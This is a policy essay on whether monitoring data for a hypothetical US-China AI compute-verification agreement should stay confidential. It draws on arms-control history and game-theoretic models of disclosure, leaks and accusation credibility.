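# Secrecy and legitimacy in international AI verification data

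## What an AI agreement would measure, and who might see the data

Verification is how the parties to an international agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. In arms control, it has meant visits to missile bases, cameras in nuclear plants and satellite photographs. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would need its own checks, and the main proposals base these largely on physical things: the specialised chips companies use to build AI models, the data centres that house the chips, and the electricity and network traffic involved. The monitoring data that inspectors would collect could show that a country is keeping its promises, but it could also reveal to a rival how a leading company builds its models or where an army does its computing.

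People therefore disagree about whether the data should be secret. Some hold that firms and powerful states will take part only if the data stay confidential. Others reply that outsiders have little reason to believe a finding about compliance that they cannot check, and that an accused government can easily deny it. A third group would keep the data secret and look for ways to let outsiders test the finding.

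### Where negotiations stand

No AI agreement with standing international monitoring exists as of early December 2026, so the dispute concerns proposals. The United States and China are still at the stage of talks. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported after their September summit in Washington that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The two governments' announcements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits but do not mention monitoring. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi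 agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States did not join them. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote on 24 November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that arrangements acceptable to both the United States and China will take further research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

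### A reference case

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a party must declare a training run or may not carry it out. Daley's agreement allows a run above the threshold if the country declares it and accepts monitoring, so each side gets warning of what the other is building without either having to stop.

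National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat, the permanent staff of a body that both countries govern, would receive specified records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If these did not match, it could ask for access to a site under agreed conditions. Daley assumes that both sides value mutual warning more than concealment. That assumption might fail if one of them expected a lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. He also leaves out the other countries that host chips and cloud services, whose cooperation a real agreement would need.

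The secretariat has to establish that the parties have described their declared runs accurately and that no other runs took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for this called compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. The data centre then argues that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

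Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used as a yardstick. A thousand of them at full speed for 30 days could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁴ operations and the secretariat can confirm what 90% of that capacity did. The unexplained 10% could have performed about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, too few for a run above the threshold within the month. But a hidden run using the same 10% would exceed the threshold in about four months, so the secretariat has to add up unexplained operations across months, and across data centres in case someone splits a run between sites. In practice, chips also work below their top speed, by an amount that depends on the task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating that amount among the unsolved problems.

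### What the data prove and what else they reveal

| Monitoring data | What they help to establish | What else they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | The most computation a country could perform | How fast it could mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which sites do national-security work |
| Power use | Whether a data centre's total activity fits its declared work | Outages, and the timing of large projects |
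| Network traffic between chips | Whether the chips are training a model together or doing something else | How a laboratory organises its computation, and with full interception its code |
| Workload logs | What ran, on which chips and for how long | Models, training data, code, and the rhythm of experiments |
| Model test results | Whether a model has an ability that the agreement restricts | How far a rival has got, and in which fields |

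An inventory is the least intrusive of these records to compile, but a military could use it as a list of targets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which each country would submit a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days and update it every 90. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. According to the paper, one advantage of gathering chips in known places is that others could disable them there if a country broke the agreement.

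Power meters show how hard a data centre is working but reveal much less about what it is working on. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could distinguish kinds of computation by power use alone when a well-resourced state is trying to hide the difference. Network traffic reveals more, because with current methods training moves far more data between chips than inference, the running of a finished model. Because of that difference, inspectors could also use a less intrusive method, limiting the connections instead of recording what passes through them. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links inside the group and an outside link that is fast enough to send out a model's answers but too slow for the group to join a large training run. The inspectors would need to see the cables but not any code.

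Workload logs come closest to direct proof, but they also expose the most information. Baker and colleagues judge that security features built into the chips could give the fullest view of what the chips are doing, provided that nobody can tamper with the chips, which is not yet assured. Test results fall outside Daley's case because his threshold is based on the amount of computation, not on what the model can do. They would matter under a rule like one that Baker and colleagues give as an illustration, which requires a developer to test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain before releasing the model widely. The verifier would then also have to confirm that the model tested was the one released.

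The right-hand column of the table understates the risk, because an analyst can combine the rows. Daley points out that a rival may be able to infer the pace of a laboratory's experiments from a series of bare totals, and can combine those totals with satellite images, job advertisements, publications and chip purchases. A country that hands over a harmless-looking log today also has to consider what better analytical systems will extract from it later.

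### Secret from whom, and which part

Secrecy can apply separately to the raw monitoring data, the methods of collecting and analysing them, the findings, and the rules on who may see what. Negotiators have long kept some of these secret and made others public. The START I treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, was public, but an attached agreement on the coordinates and layout of missile sites was classified. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, which is public, commits the agency to protect the commercial and industrial secrets that its inspectors learn. Intelligence services commonly share material on condition that the recipient not pass it on without the originator's consent, and the ban may extend to the bodies that oversee the recipient.

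Proposals for AI that agree on keeping the raw data closed still differ on how open the methods should be. Baker and colleagues want all sides to vet the monitoring devices and favour open designs for some of the hardware, which would open the method to inspection without releasing the data. For the most sensitive tests of how someone might cheat, Daley proposes a panel that both sides trust. It would protect the methods, which could serve as a guide to evasion, and release the conclusions with their ranges of uncertainty.

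For each of the four things, an agreement could limit access to the secretariat or extend it to some governments, usually the most powerful or those with a direct stake. It could also give access to all member governments, or to the public as well. The International Monitoring System, the global sensor network built to detect nuclear tests, supplies its data to all member governments. Approved scientists are a separate case, since an agreement could let them see data that most governments never see.

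### Who sees what in the proposals

Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their paper as an answer to how Washington and Beijing could check on each other. The more advanced methods they describe are meant to keep raw data from both governments. In one, a verifier re-runs part of a declared workload inside a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. In another, a sealed part of a chip runs only test code that both governments have approved, and neither government obtains the model. Most of the methods they survey need years of development, and they expect that in many cases foreign inspectors will have to work on site until the technology is ready. Who sees the data therefore depends partly on engineering progress.

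Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to give evidence of compliance by itself. Three are technical: features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. To keep the data confidential, trusted machines would analyse the readings without exposing them, and whistleblowers would report through narrow, non-public channels. They also warn that unrestrained verification could concentrate information and power.

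*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats each state as both a Prover, which tries to show that it complies, and a Verifier, which weighs the evidence about others. They assume the hard case, in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and a treaty covers that work too. They propose combining special-purpose hardware in the data centres with a jointly verified data centre for privacy-preserving computation, and they think a few years of serious effort could make this work. In all three papers, the ideal is for machines to process the secret data and for people to see only the result, so that fewer people have access to the data than in any secretariat.

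The treaty draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Its secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, would have to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. Article X lists declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and registers, and forbids the body to filter or withhold any of this from either country. The drafters reason that both countries will insist on reaching their own conclusions.

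Other members get much less. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, may invite selected countries to its discussions and give them relevant sensitive information. A member that raises a complaint may receive "appropriate information" from the Council, but under the draft, the Council decides what is appropriate. Members may also gather their own intelligence. Article X does not provide for publishing monitoring data or findings.

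The inequality is greatest for supervised training. A laboratory in France or Japan that wanted to carry out a supervised run would have to report all its training code and data to the technical body, and inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, on the premises. The draft gives the laboratory some protection. Staff of the technical body see the data under supervision, the system logs their access, and inspectors may not remove any data. The draft also requires inspectors on special visits to suspected sites to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. This requirement is compatible with the ban on filtering only if inspectors select the relevant information at the site, because whatever reaches the technical body goes on to both powers.

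### Two senses of legitimacy

Whether countries outside such a circle should accept its findings is a question of legitimacy, which can be normative or perceived. Normative legitimacy is an institution's right to have its findings accepted, which might rest on its competence, its even-handedness and its readiness to answer for mistakes. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among governments or the public, that it has this right. An institution can have one without the other. If the secretariat in Daley's case reported that neither country had hidden a training run, Congress might disbelieve it even if its work was flawless, while a careless secretariat might be trusted for years. Daley is concerned with perception when he warns that there can be no shared assurance if the parties distrust the expert panel or the way it handles their information. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues are also concerned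 with perception when they concede that gentler inspection of military data centres could damage their agreement if others thought it unfair. The normative question about their draft is whether the rest of the world ought to accept the technical body's findings. This is harder to answer, and counting the governments that do accept them would not settle it. The Council's members appoint the body's head, pay for its regular budget and can each veto its decisions, and either can block a special inspection of its own territory.

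## The case for keeping the data confidential

Defenders of limiting verification data to a small group argue that wider access would often mean no agreement at all, though countries outside the group have reason to find the limit unfair. The records a verifier needs can expose a laboratory's secrets, which Baker and colleagues say include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms and user data. A rival who obtains them can copy or counter what the owner has spent heavily to build. The owner can refuse to take part, since nobody can force a powerful state into a treaty. If the agreement requires wide access, the most important activity will go unmonitored, because the states and firms with the most important data will stay out or will join only after negotiators have dropped every rule that needs sensitive data to verify.

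Several writers on AI verification accept much of this case. Baker and colleagues infer from past agreements that avoiding leaks that endanger a state's security is politically crucial, and that avoiding leaks of trade secrets matters too, but less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats verification as a technical problem but concedes that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions may limit it before the technology does. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, presents new tools as a way to make AI governance credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. Still, states have sometimes let foreign inspectors into missile factories, so a general dislike of inspection cannot explain why they accept some inspections and refuse others.

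### Transparency against security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation for why states seldom agree to limit arms, even though a deal could give both sides the same result as an arms race without the great expense. Fear of secret cheating is not a sufficient reason, because a state that meant to comply could prove it by opening its territory to inspectors. The problem, they argue, is that inspectors would learn more than whether the state is complying.

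Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that might monitor it. In each period, the arming state can secretly invest in weapons at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability *λ*, and then everyone learns of it. If it fails, the other state still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. A deal saves the two sides the costs of arming and conflict. Call this saving *S*. It is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw as a punishment. In slightly simplified notation, the arming state keeps its word if

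*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

where *G* is how much better off it would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and *δ* discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of discovery, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 1, *λ* is 10%, *S* is 10 and *G* is 60, with no discounting. The expected gain from cheating is then 5, and the monitoring state must have at least a 44% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapons are more decisive and *G* is 100, the minimum rises to 89%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

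Spies and satellites alone can sometimes detect enough for a deal to hold. The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s and 1930s without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. Where outside observation falls short, the arming state has to cooperate, for instance by admitting inspectors. If inspectors learned only whether it was arming, the two sides could safely raise the detection rate *τ* as far as necessary and always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors may also learn where a base is weak or how many other weapons it holds. The more they learn, the better the monitoring state would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more by using the knowledge than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this upper limit on safe openness the security requirement. In the example, if the arming state can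 safely allow a detection rate of up to 60%, a deal is possible when the other side needs 44% but not when it needs 89%.

A state can refuse inspection without having broken any rule. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the programmes and also guarded his life. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if Iraq could have proved its compliance without exposing Saddam to his enemies, it would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is a bold claim, because a government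 that was trying to remove Saddam might have wanted more than assurance about his weapons.

Negotiators can sometimes soften the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The treaty the two sides signed in 1987 gave inspectors narrower access. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

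For AI, the severity of this trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look at and what other secrets are in the same building. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the mixture of civilian and military uses affects arms control. It compares missile silos, which are fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley draws on this comparison and places large AI clusters in between. They consume a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the army.

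An agreement that only limited the number of very large data centres might therefore resemble the naval treaties. According to an analysis that *How to Catch a GPU* relies on, verifiers can detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also includes a promise, borrowed from Cold War treaties, not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other remote sensing. But as Baker and colleagues note, verifiers can find a data centre and still be far from knowing what it is used for. Verifying a threshold for training runs requires that knowledge, so it probably also requires cooperation that exposes secrets.

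### Disclosure dilemmas

Coe and Vaynman focus on what one opponent learns about the other. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Secrets in Global Governance*, ask what happens when evidence about compliance reaches a wider audience. They call private information sensitive if its wide release would let others adapt in ways that harm whoever disclosed it, and they call this harm the adaptation cost. Disclosure may also bring an incrimination benefit, the political gain from proving a rival's violation or one's own innocence. A government that expects both faces a disclosure dilemma, and without some remedy it usually stays silent.

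Disclosing intelligence lets the people under observation adapt by changing their telephones, moving their equipment or arresting the informant. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to return to the sites and scatter the evidence, as Carnegie and Carson recount. Disclosing company data lets competitors adapt. In 1998, Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry, and Canada held back much of the information that could have helped to clear it. An AI agreement would create both problems. An intelligence agency that knew of a hidden data centre might have to reveal its source to prove it, and a laboratory under suspicion might be able to clear itself only with logs that showed competitors how it trains its models.

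Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why removing the sensitive details and publishing the rest, which intelligence officers call scrubbing, often fails to solve the problem. First, the details may be the evidence. A trade dispute can depend on a firm's balance sheet or its contracts with suppliers, and peacekeepers who hear only that someone has broken a ceasefire cannot check the claim or follow it up. Second, the source usually has a stake in the outcome, so an audience that sees only the conclusion has good reason to suspect manipulation. If a laboratory announced only a total of 8 × 10²³ operations, below a threshold of 10²⁴, its rivals would have to trust the figure.

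Carnegie and Carson propose that a government give the details only to an international body, whose experts compare them with other evidence and publish a conclusion. After the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted procedures of this kind, the United States supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors to indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some process for confidential information. This shows that there is demand for secrecy, but not how much secrecy improves cooperation, which they also tested statistically at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

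Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that would report only whether a state was complying. They warn that this helps only if both sides trust the third party to report violations and keep spies out, and the CIA's penetration of the Iraq inspections is a reason for doubt. According to Carnegie and Carson, imperfect protection can still be useful. An official at one organisation told them that its members expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems, but the systems still kept out nearly everyone else. This would be less reassuring in an AI agreement, where those few states might include the ones whose rivalry made the agreement necessary.

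The theory does not fit AI monitoring exactly. Carnegie and Carson mostly discuss information that governments choose to hand over. They observe that states rarely let an international body collect intelligence or company secrets itself, because they fear for their sovereignty and suspect the body might use its powers against them. Daley's secretariat would receive records that national law required laboratories to keep, which is a larger concession. Confidentiality can make honest disclosure less risky, but it gives cheats no reason to report themselves, so compulsory records and inspections would have to deal with them.

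### Whose secrets, and whose advantage

Secrecy can protect a country even when rivals suspect what it is hiding. A rival that can only guess at a country's AI capacity has to allow for the possibility that the country is stronger than it looks. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a risk it could accept only while other countries did not know. France relied on a British guarantee against German attack, and ministers feared that proof of what one called the "bareness of the cupboard" would make the guarantee worthless. However, rivals may already know much of what a government calls secret. Carnegie and Carson accept that there is no dilemma if others know the information anyway, if it is too old to use, or if they lack the means to act on it. The location of a data centre that appears in commercial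 satellite pictures is a weak candidate for protection, and last year's power readings may be too.

Officials can also use confidentiality to hide embarrassment or wrongdoing. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to release its firms' input costs, saying that disclosure would put them at a disadvantage. Outsiders could not tell whether this was true or whether the figures would have proved an illegal subsidy. The Soviet army had long resisted inspections for security reasons, but in the 1980s the country's political leaders decided that the army was mostly covering up waste and incompetence. They then accepted inspections, which helped to make the missile treaty possible. These leaders tested the army's claim of secrecy without first having to show the secrets to a foreigner. To do the same with an AI laboratory, a government would need engineers who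 understood the work and did not depend on the laboratory.

A confidential system also gives power to those who supply the evidence. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to submit material about rivals and withhold what they know about friends, and the body's staff cannot tell what is missing. They argue that a body can still gain a reputation for analysing fairly whatever it receives, even if the evidence is one-sided. That reputation may be enough for perceived legitimacy, but it does less for normative legitimacy, since a body that examines only one side's suspects is not even-handed, however careful its analysis. Compulsory records from every large data centre would reduce the problem, but leads about undeclared sites would still come largely from the few countries with strong intelligence services.

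### How many recipients are too many?

A state may be less willing to join an agreement if more governments can see its data. Suppose joining brings the state a benefit of 10, a leak of its data would bring a loss of 50, and each government with access has an independent 2% chance of leaking. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the expected loss is 50 times that. With 5 recipients, the chance is 9.6% and the expected loss is about 4.8, so the state joins. With 187, the scale of a nearly universal treaty, the chance is 97.7% and the expected loss is about 49, so it refuses. The state would accept at most 11 recipients, because with 12 the expected loss exceeds the benefit.

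The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, the state joins wherever the expected loss is below 10.

| Assumption | Expected loss with 5 recipients | Expected loss with 187 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.8 | 48.9 |
| Each recipient leaks with a probability of 0.1% | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| A leak costs 10 instead of 50 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| Either all recipients leak or none do | 1.0 | 1.0 |
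| The 2% risk recurs every year for ten years, while the total benefit stays at 10 | 31.8 | 50.0 |

If a leak would harm a state less than the agreement benefits it, the state can share its data with any number of governments. The number of recipients also matters little if leaks have a common cause. For example, if the main danger is that one intelligence service breaks into the secretariat's computers, an extra recipient adds hardly any risk. The draft by Scher and colleagues would bind staff to confidentiality and punish leaks as crimes. This might lower the risk from the secretariat, but would not by itself make a ministry's network in another country any safer.

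The calculation also treats all recipients alike. If the rival that a state fears most is entitled to the data, the state loses 50 immediately, without any leak, and refuses even if that rival is the only recipient. For the United States and China, what the other can see may therefore matter more than how many smaller countries can see it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both see everything, so secrecy protects each against the rest of the world but not against its main competitor. Scher and colleagues in effect assume that both would value the agreement enough to accept that.

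Wider access could also raise the benefit above 10 by persuading more governments that the agreement works. But the benefit would have to be almost five times as large to offset the risk of 187 recipients.

### When publicity weakens the rule

The argument so far has been about protecting the owner of the data, but Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can also damage the rule itself. Under what they call the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns of many violations may conclude that others care less about the rule than it had thought, and that breaking it would do little harm to its reputation. Under the threat mechanism, a state learns that a neighbour or enemy has gained a dangerous advantage and breaks the rule to defend itself.

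In one model, an enforcer discovers a violation that other states cannot see. The enforcer does best to publicise the violation if pressure can make the violator stop, because other states then see the rule upheld, or if nobody is likely to follow the violator's example. It conceals the violation only when it cannot reverse it and expects the news to provoke more violations.

Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with 13 cases in which the United States knew about a secret nuclear weapons programme. It kept five of them secret: Israel's, India's, South Africa's, Pakistan's and, before 1990, Iraq's. In each case, American officials thought that the country would not give in to pressure and that others might follow it. By 1969, they had concluded that Israel had a bomb. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or weapons of their own, and that countries further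 away would be less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret.

Washington may also have stayed silent to protect its allies. Carnegie and Carson reply that Iraq and India were not allies, though they concede that Pakistan's case had more than one sufficient explanation. They rely mainly on American documents, which are good evidence of what officials believed but cannot show that publicity would have spread nuclear weapons. They also recognise that governments that know the enforcer sometimes hides violations may suspect violations that never took place and arm in response. An international body with less freedom to choose what it reports might reduce that danger.

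For AI, this reasoning would justify hiding some findings as well as the data. It cannot apply between the parties to Daley's agreement, because each joins to be warned of what the other is doing, but it could apply to third countries. Suppose the secretariat discovers an undeclared run after the developer has trained and copied the model, when, as Daley notes, it is too late for a warning. A public announcement might then persuade other governments that restraint had failed and that they should start large projects of their own. If the violator could still stop the run, the same reasoning would favour announcing it.

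### Daley's feedback loop

A more precise instrument could establish compliance with less intrusion. But Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, cautions that improved monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because states also have to consider how the extra information could harm them. Daley argues that this problem can be self-reinforcing in AI.

When a government fears that a rival will learn about more than compliance from its monitoring data, it restricts the data. The rival then becomes less certain that no hidden training run has taken place, and its politicians and officials cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying, and the cycle repeats. Better AI analysis can recover some of the lost certainty, but it also makes leaks of other secrets harder to limit,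 so the inspected government plans for the worst case. Technically stronger monitoring can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

During the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and on-site inspections were also an opportunity for spying. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban also used a real technical uncertainty, the possibility that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. They assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard evasion would be.

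Nobody has yet observed the whole loop in an AI agreement, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, credible protection for the data from the start would let governments supply more of it and leave opponents less doubt to exploit. Daley proposes filterability, the ability to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and to show that this was done. He expects it to slow the loop but not stop it. Secrecy can also reinforce the loop later, because many of the politicians who demand more proof would not be allowed to see the data and would have to take the secretariat's word that it resolved their doubts.

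## The case for letting outsiders see the data

A politician who has to take the secretariat's word for a finding may reasonably ask for more evidence. Advocates of wider access argue that people suspect the worst of anyone who withholds data, that outside experts catch mistakes the secretariat misses, and that an accused government can easily deny a charge nobody else can check. They also argue that a body owes an explanation to the people who have to obey its findings. This last argument is moral and would hold even if openness persuaded nobody. The other three are predictions about how people behave, so evidence can count against them.

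### Withheld data and suspicion

Withholding information can backfire even when nobody lies. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a single seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller cannot put a false number on the label but may say as little as he likes. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. They assume that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. Economists call this unravelling, because sellers with the best products disclose first, which makes the others look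 worse.

The same could happen among countries in an AI agreement. Suppose each country has between 0 and 100 units of computing time that outsiders cannot account for, with every amount equally likely, and a forbidden training run takes more than 80. Each country knows its own figure and can prove it. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 50, so every country below 50 gains by publishing. The average among the silent countries is then 75, so those between 50 and 75 publish too, and the average rises to 87.5. This continues until outsiders assume that any silent country has 100 units, enough for a forbidden run.

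This result depends on disclosure itself doing a country no harm. Suppose instead that the proof exposes secrets, and that a country dislikes this as much as having outsiders add 30 units to their estimate. A country with 40 unexplained units then does equally well whether it publishes or stays silent. If it publishes, it bears the 40 plus another 30 for the exposed secrets. If it stays silent, outsiders assume 70, the average of everything from 40 to 100. Countries below 40 publish and the others do not. Only countries above 80 could have cheated, so the two-thirds of silent countries between 40 and 80 are innocent. If the harm from exposing secrets rises above 50 units, no country publishes and silence reveals nothing.

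Robert Verrecchia published the general version of this argument in 1983. As Zhu (2015) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a manager who faces a cost of disclosure releases news above some threshold of quality and withholds the rest. *Proprietary and nonproprietary disclosures* (1986) uses a similar idea to explain why managers disclose selectively, and defines proprietary information as information whose release lowers the value of the firm holding it. Carnegie and Carson's adaptation cost is the equivalent cost for governments. If Coe and Vaynman are right, American officials made this mistake about Iraq.

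The audience also has to know that the silent party has the information and chose to withhold it. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know". But a government may not know what a company on its territory did with its chips. And if a treaty requires the secretariat to keep every member's records closed, the closed files are not evidence against any one member. Members could still come under pressure to publish their records if others chose to do so.

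In practice, people may be less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and hid bad news, and on average they predicted the other players' reactions accurately. Many players who received no news were not sceptical enough, at least without repeated feedback. Rival governments are probably more suspicious at first than the volunteers were, but they seldom find out later what the other side was hiding.

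Suspicion is most reasonable when a country withholds something it could release with little harm to itself. A government that refuses to confirm the location of a data centre visible in satellite pictures should explain why. Its refusal to publish a laboratory's workload logs is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because an honest government would refuse too.

### Mistakes that insiders miss

Outsiders can also find honest errors. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Buchanan and the political scientist Keohane argue that it is not enough for an institution to make information available. People whose interests differ from the institution's have to check the information and put it into a form that others can use. Buchanan and Keohane also expect this scrutiny to improve officials' behaviour, because critics' knowledge is scattered among so many groups that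 officials cannot predict when somebody will put it together.

One of their examples is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food and other humanitarian goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of goods. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam and his associates. The Security Council's oversight bodies and the Secretary-General's office failed to follow the UN's procedures for accountability. An independent inquiry reported on the corruption in 2005. The case supports giving access to investigators who do not answer to the institution's managers, which is a smaller step than opening the files to everyone.

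Outsiders can find some errors from the method alone. In the earlier example of a thousand H100 chips with 10% of their capacity unexplained, the time a hidden run would need depends on what fraction of full speed the chips reach. If the secretariat assumed 30%, it would calculate that a hidden run needed 13 months to pass a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. At 50%, the run would need less than eight months. If the secretariat published how it does the calculation, an engineer who had trained models on such chips could challenge the assumption without seeing any country's logs. But someone who saw only the method could not find a mistake in the records, such as a log that assigns work to the wrong chips.

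Suppose that each independent reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing that kind of mistake and, as in the earlier example of governments, a 2% chance of leaking the records. Five reviewers would find the mistake 83% of the time and leak 10% of the time. Twenty would find it more than 99% of the time but leak 33% of the time. Most of the benefit comes from the first few reviewers, while the risk of a leak keeps growing as more are added. However, reviewers who trained in the same laboratories may all overlook the same thing, and a secretariat that picks its own reviewers may pick lenient ones. Open access would protect against both problems, because the secretariat could not choose who examined the records.

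### Accusations that nobody can check

Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a country has secretly broken the agreement. An impartial secretariat accuses 90% of violators and 5% of innocent countries. In 1,000 such cases, it would accuse 90 of the 100 violators and 45 of the 900 innocent countries. Two-thirds of its accusations would be correct, so an accusation should raise outsiders' estimate from 10% to 67%.

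Now suppose that a listener sees a 30% chance that the secretariat would accuse this country whatever the evidence, perhaps because a rival controls it. In the same 1,000 cases, the listener would expect accusations against 93 violators and about 302 innocent countries, and belief would reach only 24%. In general, belief after an accusation is

*p*[(1 − *b*)*d* + *b*] / {*p*[(1 − *b*)*d* + *b*] + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *b*)*f* + *b*]}

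where *p* is the initial chance of a violation, *d* is the share of violations that an impartial body reports, *f* is its rate of false accusations, and *b* is the chance that it would accuse regardless.

| Chance that the body would accuse regardless | Belief in a violation after the accusation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 17% |

Even slight distrust of an accuser greatly weakens its accusations. An impartial body seldom accuses the innocent, so even a 5% chance of bias almost doubles the number of false accusations that a listener should expect. When the evidence is hard for others to examine, an accused government can therefore attack the accuser's motives instead of disproving the charge. The alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020 and the accusations against Iran and Syria all led to disputes of this kind.

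More accurate monitoring would barely help. Even if the instruments let an impartial secretariat catch every violator and never accuse an innocent country, a listener who saw a 30% chance of bias would put the probability that an accused country had broken the agreement at only 27%. With the original imperfect instruments but no suspicion of bias, the listener would put it at 67%. An agreement could therefore gain more from evidence that others can check than from better sensors.

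Checkable data can remove the discount because a listener who can repeat the analysis, or knows someone who can, doesn't have to consider the secretariat's motives. But the data have to be genuine. If the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody fabricated them to incriminate the country, the listener's belief can't rise above 41%. Publishing the records would not remove that doubt, but the tamper-evident records in Daley's proposal might, if the listener had reason to trust the devices that made them.

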